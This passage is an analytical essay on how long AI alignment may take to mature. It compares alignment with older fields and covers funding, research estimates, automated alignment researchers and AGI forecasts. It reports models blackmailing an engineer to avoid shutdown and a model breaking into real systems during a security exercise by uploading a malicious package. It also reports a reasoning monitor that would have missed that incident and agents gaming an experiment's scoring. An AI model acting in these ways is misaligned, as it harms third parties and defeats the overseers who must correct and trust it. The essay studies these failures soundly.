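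Three more agendas began in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed practical problems in machine learning, such as systems exploiting loopholes in how they are scored. MIRI's *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* applied the institute's concerns to trained systems. Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley to study machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it.

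The best candidate for the field's founding result came in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from human preferences. Two more programmes, mechanistic interpretability and the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), started around 2020. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) traces mechanistic interpretability to a 2021 paper about "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations" inside language models. ARC was founded the same year.

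ARC wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without having to observe it. If a model does so on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has only a 0.1 percent chance of catching it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes methods that estimate such quantities from the model's parameters. One of these methods already beats random testing on simple networks with random parameters. To use this on a real chatbot, ARC would also have to handle the inputs that real users send and write a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

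Geoffrey Miller estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old in the early 2020s, which would mean it started between about 2007 and 2012, but none of these agendas began in that period.

### The first useful product

The 2017 method starts with people comparing two pieces of a system's behaviour and choosing the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each piece a score *r* that predicts their choices:

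P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the original system to earn high scores. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

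In January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its customers, and ChatGPT followed that November. The method reached the product milestone five years after the founding result. Raters had preferred the answers of one such model to those of an ordinary model with more than 100 times as many parameters. But customers wanted a more helpful assistant, and their satisfaction is weak evidence that the method would control a system more capable than its raters, because it rewards answers people approve of, including wrong answers they mistake for right ones.

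### Whether the field could survive without its founders

To be self-sustaining, alignment would have to keep most of its people and money without its founders or its largest funder. Two of its oldest research groups, MIRI's technical research and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ended in 2024, according to Stephen McAleese, who compiled lists of AI safety organisations in 2022 and 2025. The field still grew, by his count, from about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 to 600 in 2025.

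The field would find it harder to do without its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Transformer, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and that federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. About 140 of the 620 technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or the British government's AI Security Institute, and roughly 125 more worked in university groups. The other 355 or so were mostly at non-profits and start-ups, and many of the non-profits depend on a few donors.

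McAleese probably undercounted the companies, and commercial demand is rising. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Alignment may have become self-sustaining around 2025, but nobody has published the funding breakdown that would show whether it did.

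| Milestone | Date | Years from 2001 | Years from 2014 | Years from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First useful product | 2022 | 21 | 8 | 5 |
| Self-sustaining field | about 2025, if at all | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| Reliable practice | not reached by 2026 | at least 25 | at least 12 | at least 9 |

The eight successful fields in Snodin and Kinniment's study became self-sustaining a median of 18 years after they began. Alignment is slower than that if counted from Yudkowsky's paper and faster if counted from any of the later agendas.

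### What present methods can do

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to avoid such behavior. It measured how often the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

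| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour did little unless the model also gave good reasons for it. Training on advice gave the most encouraging result, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments. The model trained this way also did best on a separate, broader audit. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

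Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that explanations affect the values a model learns. They first trained two models on different documents about how each was meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

### Where they fail

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic ran security exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found four incidents in which models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's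 database.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Investigators reran it from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of a similar task, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

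Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards, which Anthropic had switched off for the exercise, would have blocked the attack. The company calls alignment "unsettled science". It reports that the models never pursued goals beyond the exercise or hid what they had done.

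The test for reliable practice requires a published record with an acceptable failure rate, and these incidents show why alignment doesn't have one. Developers can measure how often a model fails a particular test, but they don't know how that rate relates to how often the model fails in use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

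Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams have moved away from that slow agenda only about five years after it began.

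### Olah's scale of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard people think AI safety is, with five marks on the scale: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. At the steam engine mark, engineers could make AI safe by fixing faults as they find them. At Apollo, it would take an enormous organised effort. At P versus NP, it may take a new idea, however many people work on it.

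The scale therefore mostly measures the amount of work up to Apollo, and beyond that it measures how much the work depends on an insight that nobody has had.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks alignment is trivial or comparable to the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults they can detect. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but argues that researchers have little evidence against Apollo-level difficulty, because the hardest part will be overseeing systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, agrees in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode". On this view, good results with today's models don't show whether alignment is as hard as the steam engine or as hard as Apollo.

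### Comparing the work in person-years

In a 2026 essay, Roger Dearnaley tried to place alignment on Olah's scale by comparing person-years of work. He estimated that people have put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001, compared with 15,000 to 30,000 for steam engines and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

He then asked how far each field had got after the same amount of work.

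| Person-years | Steam engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | about 1870: regular inspections, thermodynamics half built | about 1945: V-2 missiles |
| 10,000 | 1880s: close to done | about 1950: captured V-2s, first American designs |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: nearly or fully done | about 1954: a test missile with a range of 200 miles |

Dearnaley judges that alignment is less finished than steam safety was at that stage and more finished than rocketry was. He guesses it is 10 to 20 percent done. If so, the whole job would take between 18,000 person-years (3,600 ÷ 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 ÷ 0.1). The low figure is within the range for steam engines, and the high one is about a thirteenth of the work that went into Apollo.

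The wide range matters less for the time remaining. If a field grows at a steady rate *g* and has done a share *f* of its work, the years left are

*t* = ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

McAleese found that the number of technical researchers grew by 21 percent a year. At that rate, a field that is 10 percent done would take another 12 years to finish, and one that is 20 percent done would take about eight. Doubling the growth rate would cut the time to between five and seven years. Dearnaley recommends roughly this because he thinks superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years.

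### How good the counts are

The upper and lower limits come from AI models. Dearnaley asked versions of Claude and ChatGPT to extend McAleese's data to people McAleese had left out, such as academics and part-time researchers. Claude's estimates ran from 3,800 to 12,600 person-years. Two of ChatGPT's three were much higher, reaching 26,000. The models disagreed mostly about how much to multiply McAleese's numbers by, and Dearnaley found no clear reason for this. He took the lowest and highest figures and added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how neural networks learn.

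McAleese's lists give each organisation's founding year and recent staff numbers, which allows a simple check. Multiplying staff by years gives nearly 3,600 person-years of technical work up to 2025 and nearly 2,900 of policy, governance and advocacy, or about 6,400 in all. This somewhat overstates the work done in the early years, because it assumes that each organisation always had its present size. Dearnaley's broader definition should give a larger total, so his lower limit of 3,600 is probably too low unless policy work is excluded.

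The lists overcount some groups and undercount others. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. A researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre commented that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and someone at a Cambridge institute thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations, which misses many academics.

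The amount of progress made in a person-year also varies between people and eras. One of Dearnaley's readers argued that researchers today achieve more in a year than Victorian engineers did, because they have better tools and share results faster, and that a few people produce most of the important work. Dearnaley replied that he had based his 10 to 20 percent estimate on the field's recent progress, so it already reflects modern productivity. This answers the objection to his estimate of the work remaining, but not to his comparison with steam engines and rockets. His steam total also stops at about 1900, when American boilers were still killing hundreds of people a year.

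Dearnaley's weakest number is the share of alignment work already done. He reached it largely by going through a 2022 list of reasons why alignment might fail and judging which still apply. For example, he thinks the worry that programmers could never write down human values no longer applies, because language models learn a great deal about those values from text. But nobody can judge the size of problems that have not appeared yet. By his figures, rocket engineers in 1954 had done less than 1 percent of the work needed to put people on the Moon, and most informed observers of the time would have said a landing was decades or generations away. The landing came 15 years later because governments hired far more people.

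### Whether more researchers make the work go faster

All these sums assume that two researchers accomplish twice as much as one. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose complaint prompted Miller's comment, thought that alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time, but he thought each new leader sets off in a new direction. He thought assistants and good support might make one leader twice as fast.

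In his simplest model, every leader's approach would work after 30 years of study. Adding leaders then saves no time at all, because the first to start is still the first to finish. Soares admits that real approaches would take different lengths of time, so extra people help somewhat. Suppose each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and all begin together. The fastest of *n* approaches takes an average of

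10 + 40/(*n* + 1) years.

It takes one leader 30 years on average, three leaders 20 and seven leaders 15. No number of leaders could bring the time below ten years. If their work added up perfectly, seven leaders would need only a little over four years.

Soares offers little evidence. He names five researchers with separate programmes, most of them theoretical, and mentions his own failed attempts to get people to combine their efforts. Winer describes the opposite experience at ARC, where part of the theory is "extremely parallelizable". One academic can extend the estimation methods to the networks behind chatbots while another works on a different kind of computation. Experiments like those of Kutasov and colleagues should be even easier to combine, because several teams can try different training data on the same test and keep whatever works.

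Research can also produce little progress when researchers share a mistake. For years, interpretability researchers believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, so they built elaborate tools to separate those ideas. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, he finds that at least 99 percent are easy to interpret. If this also holds for large language models, much of the work on separating ideas was unnecessary, but measuring progress in person-years would count all of it.

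Dearnaley thinks alignment will mostly resemble air safety, where engineers add one precaution after another, and he doubts that success depends entirely on a single missing idea. If he is right, most of the work should build on earlier work, and his totals are a reasonable guide. But if overseeing systems more capable than people requires an idea that nobody has had, the field could reach 100,000 person-years without getting much closer to finding it.

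## Whether AI researchers shorten the wait

The older fields all matured through human labour. Researchers trained for years before they could contribute, and if Geoffrey Miller is right, it took a new generation to criticise the founders properly. In alignment, machines may be able to do much of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says such a system could also work on alignment. If it can, the decades that cryptography or molecular biology needed may be a poor guide to how long alignment will take.

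### Answers that a computer can check

AI has sped up research most where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

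The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One checker finished in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had also used Lean for its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

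People could trust the Riemann proof before they understood it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities still look forward to mathematicians explaining its ideas. But the checks only work because mathematicians agreed long ago on what the hypothesis states, and alignment researchers have no agreed statement to prove.

Cryptographers were in a similar position before Goldwasser and Micali defined security in 1982. A machine that could prove any theorem would not have alerted RSA's inventors to the yes-or-no leak, but after 1982 it might have saved much of the 11 years it took to get practical schemes with proofs. AI could likewise greatly speed up agent foundations once someone has stated its problems precisely, but stating them precisely may be the slowest part.

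### How much research AI does now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

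Models do less well on the work that AI companies actually give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with the companies' own figures for the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Success also depends heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model.

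Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its research AI does, one of three measures it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent by August, as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26 percent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35 percent faster (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35).

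The actual speed-up seems to be larger, probably because AI also helps with the work that people lead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

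### Experiments in automated alignment research

These figures mostly concern research that makes AI more capable. Two experiments tested whether AI can do alignment research as well.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, which studied how a weak model can teach a stronger one. People may one day have to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for them. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

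share recovered = (*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*),

where *W* is the weak teacher's score, *C* is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers, and *S* is its score when it learns from the teacher. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

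The result did not fully carry over to other settings. The best method, which the agents developed on chat data, recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so the trial doesn't show that such methods always fail on large models. But the agents had tended to exploit peculiarities of the small models and datasets they were given.

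In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against this problem more carefully. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
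2. It proposed a new method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also an AI model, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

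The program combined the safety scores using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents. On that test, the top method did better than the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, though these were still small by commercial standards.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The researchers submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

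The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of that score could be luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results either. At least for problems with good tests, this counts against Nate Soares's view that alignment research depends on a few people who can lead it, although people still chose the problems and the tests.

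Cheap AI labour also makes comparisons in person-years less informative. The first experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, including training. Dearnaley's low estimate for all AI safety work since 2001 is 3,600 person-years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, the same number of agent-hours would cost about $160 million. Nobody knows how many agent-hours equal one person-hour on a hard problem, but the number of hours worked no longer limits research on problems that are easy to test.

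### Research without a score

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. Anthropic chose its problem for that reason, and says most alignment problems are less neat and often "fuzzier" than those in capabilities research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. One reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is harder when nobody can define success or when it takes years to confirm. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics.

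AI models' research judgement may still be improving. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes testing models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. The models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another model, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

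Another objection is that people may not be able to trust an AI's work on alignment. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher, which defeated the purpose of the study. Another agent ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries because it knew what a real solution should look like. On a problem that people can't judge well, a similar trick could pass for a discovery. Chen and colleagues cite this danger as a reason to begin with failures that have objective tests.

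The objection is most serious for the central problem, overseeing systems more capable than people. A model strong enough to solve this problem may be too strong for people to check, while a weaker one may not find the answer. Supporters hope to avoid this by taking small steps. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a reliable way for weak models to teach strong ones, researchers could use it to train agents that judge fuzzier work, and those agents could help with the next problem. But the method would have to work on fuzzy problems before anyone could reliably test it on them. Anthropic also warns that rare faults in today's models could become more common as the models build their successors.

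Large numbers of AI researchers may not replace the independent criticism that Miller thought a new generation brought. When Anthropic started its nine copies without giving them different suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Copies of one model may share blind spots, as a founder's students do. Variety mattered less in the second experiment, where scores kept rising although the range of ideas did not widen.

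### The bottleneck calculation

Even trustworthy AI researchers would shorten only part of the wait. Suppose an alignment agenda would take people 30 years, 20 for thinking and 10 for testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster and leaves the testing unchanged, the agenda takes

20 ÷ 10 + 10 = 12 years.

The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The table shows how long the 30-year agenda would take if AI sped up a different share of the work or sped it up by a different amount.

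| Thinking and testing, in years at the human pace | Thinking twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 2 | 16 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 and 10 | 20 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 10 and 20 | 25 | 21 | 20.1 |

In the middle row, raising the speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves less than two years, while halving the testing time would save five years.

Nobody has measured the split for alignment, but arguments about capabilities research give a rough idea of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers' labour went about five times as fast. By the formula above, labour would then account for about 62 percent of the time. The same article quotes Anthropic as believing that a doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up the company had observed. If that means a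 40-fold speed-up, labour accounts for about 51 percent. If thinking became ten times as fast, a 30-year agenda would take about 13 years with the first share and 16 with the second. The eightfold disagreement about the speed-up needed therefore changes the length of the agenda by only about three years.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling METR found already rules out the most pessimistic views of how much a shortage of computing power limits research. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later.

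The split will differ between alignment agendas. Chen and colleagues needed only half an hour to train each model, so work of that kind resembles the top row. Work on overseeing much stronger systems may resemble the bottom row, since some tests can't be run until those systems exist. AI can also speed up testing, as it did in finding the attack on the HAWK signature scheme. But this report's test for reliable practice requires a track record of five years of published results, so even a perfect method invented tomorrow could not pass it before 2031. Someone might accept millions of automated trials in place of some of those years, but only if the trials resembled real use, and Anthropic's security incidents suggest that this is hard to arrange.

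### Whether alignment gains more than capability

The same AI researchers also bring stronger AI sooner. Let *L* be the years that alignment would need at the old pace, and *C* the years until AI that requires it. If AI speeds up alignment by a factor *a* and capability by a factor *c*, alignment is ready in time only when

*L* ÷ *a* < *C* ÷ *c*, or equivalently *a* ÷ *c* > *L* ÷ *C*.

Suppose the 30-year agenda has to be finished before the arrival of AI that would take 15 years at the old pace. Alignment then has to speed up more than twice as much as capability. If both go twice as fast, alignment takes 15 years and the AI arrives in seven and a half. If capability goes twice as fast and AI makes the thinking in alignment ten times faster, the agenda still takes 12 years, only 2.5 times as fast overall, because the ten years of testing don't get shorter. Even if the thinking took no time,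 the testing alone would finish after the AI arrived.

AI researchers could help alignment more than capabilities research for a while. Alignment is a small field, so a given number of AI researchers adds proportionally more to it, and the two experiments show that some of its problems need little computing power. Companies can also choose to assign more of their models' time to alignment. But capabilities research has more goals that a computer can score, and success there makes money directly. The experiments do not show which effect is larger, because neither compared the agents' gains in alignment with what the same agents would have achieved in capabilities research.

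Slowing capability progress would also improve the ratio. In the example, if capability kept its old pace while the thinking in alignment research went ten times faster, the agenda would finish three years before the AI arrived. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic supports having the option to slow down so that alignment research can keep up, and expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did too. Systems to verify this do not yet exist, and Anthropic notes that comparable systems for arms control took decades to build.

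## Forecasts for alignment agendas and the objections to them

The 30-year agenda in those calculations was hypothetical. Recorded intervals from the histories of older fields could replace it, but they range from 13 years to more than 79, depending on the field and the dates one picks.

### Two counts for five fields

The table gives two counts of years for each field. The short count runs from the founding result to the first practical use outside the research community, and the long count runs from the first deliberate public work to reliable practice.

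| Field | Short count | Years | Long count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Diffie and Hellman (1976) to Lotus Notes (1989) | 13 | Diffie and Hellman (1976) to 2023 | 47 |
| Computer security | Anderson's report (1972) to Multics's B2 grade (1985) | 13 | Ware's paper (1967), not there by 2026 | at least 59 |
| Safety engineering (boilers) | Franklin Institute experiments (1831) to the inspection law (1852) | 21 | The same experiments to Britain's low death toll (1905) | 74 |
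| Molecular biology | Avery's experiment (1944) to Humulin (1982) | 38 | Rockefeller programme (1933) to about 1991 | 58 |
| Bioethics | Beecher's article (1966) to shared principles (1979) | 13 | Nuremberg Code (1947), not there by 2026 | at least 79 |

Some entries fit these milestones loosely, since an inspection law and a set of ethical principles are not products. Boilers represent all of safety engineering here, but aircraft would give similar numbers. Counting from 1946, aircraft safety took 23 years to reach a general written standard and at least 72 years to reach one airline death per ten million boardings.

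The median short count is 13 years. The long counts are harder to summarise because computer security and bioethics are censored cases, meaning that they have not yet reached the end point. Cryptography and molecular biology took less than 59 years and bioethics will take more than 74, so the median must lie between 59 and 74, depending on when computer security reaches the end point. If the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 mean that cryptography had not reached it by 2023, the median could rise but not fall.

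### Dates for alignment

Alignment has three plausible starting points. Yudkowsky published his plan for friendly AI in 2001, MIRI set out its mathematical agenda in 2014, and mechanistic interpretability and ARC's theoretical work began around 2020.

| Counting from | Median short count (13 years) | Longest short count (38) | Shortest long count (47) | Median long count (59–74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
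| 2001 | 2014 | 2039 | 2048 | 2060–2075 |
| 2014 | 2027 | 2052 | 2061 | 2073–2088 |
| 2020 | 2033 | 2058 | 2067 | 2079–2094 |

The field as a whole already has a useful product, because OpenAI began selling models trained on human preferences in 2022. The short count therefore matters only for agendas that have produced no such product, such as MIRI's, while the long count matters for all of them. If alignment reaches reliable practice before 2048, it will have matured faster than all five older fields, regardless of the starting point used. Geoffrey Miller's 30 to 40 years, counted from 2014, would end between 2044 and 2054.

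### Allowing for the years already spent

As an agenda continues without success, a forecaster should drop the past cases that succeeded in less time. MIRI's 2014 agenda is 12 years old, and none of the five short counts is below 13, so the forecast stays at 2027 for now. If 2027 ends without a useful result, three of the five cases drop out. The other two took 21 and 38 years, which would point to 2035 and 2052. One more year without a useful result would thus move the forecast by at least eight years, mainly because there are only five cases.

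A long wait should also lower the forecaster's confidence that the agenda will ever work. Let *q* be the chance of eventual success that one gave it at the start, and *F* the share of successful agendas that have succeeded by this age. Then

P(it still succeeds, given no success so far) = *q*(1 − *F*) ÷ (1 − *qF*).

If *q* is 50 percent and *F* is 0.6, the share of the five fields that had finished within 13 years, the chance falls to 29 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.7). The five histories cannot be used to estimate *q*, because historians mostly write about fields that grew.

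In the summer of 2022, Apart Research, an AI safety group, asked fourteen people at a gathering in London when they expected alignment to be solved. Very few had thought about it, and their answers ended at 2037. Apart then drew a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. The curve gives about a 24 percent chance of a solution by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2050. When Apart compared it with a public forecast of AGI from the prediction site Metaculus, it found a 59 percent chance that alignment would be solved first.

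Apart chose the curve only for illustration, so these percentages are not evidence about alignment. It also proposed that a panel of 15 experts decide whether something counts as a solution. The panel could accept a solution years before anyone had the track record that reliable practice requires.

The curve is still useful for showing how to update. It gave a 16 percent chance of a solution before 2027, and none has come. The chance of one by 2030 is now

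(0.24 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16) = 0.10,

or 10 percent instead of 24. The median moves from 2037 to 2039. The chance by 2050 hardly changes, falling from 90 to 88 percent.

### When advanced AI may arrive

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. The median respondent gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and 50 percent by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including a good deal of physical work.

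A broader panel expects a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May, when the median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). The experts' median moves into the late 2050s after including the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century.

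The panel's definition left out physical jobs but required AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every other occupation, so the wording may explain part of the gap between the surveys. Selection probably explains more, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety, and people who don't work on it are rarely invited to such a summit.

The newest forecasts give much shorter timelines. After METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

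Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR measured only how fast AI research is going. People who expect a long wait have always doubted something else, that AI that excels at AI research can quickly master everything else. Tadepalli also distrusts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if the speed-up were sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent of headcount.

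Recent AI progress gives some reason to move the panel's dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The panel expected the best model to complete tasks of three to four hours 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but a model reached three hours and six minutes at that success rate before the survey had closed.

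But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks forecasters who moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should hold a narrow forecast. His median for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

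Whether alignment matures in time depends at least as much on the choice of AI forecast as on the choice of alignment history. The median short count from 2020 ends in 2033, the same year as the safety leaders' median for AGI. The fastest route to reliable practice, 47 years from 2001, ends in 2048, which is 15 years after the safety leaders' median but two years before the experts' 2050. Apart's updated curve gives a 3 percent chance of a solution before 2028, 22 percent before 2033 and 88 percent before 2050.

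### If the first serious failure is fatal

If a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies predicts, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

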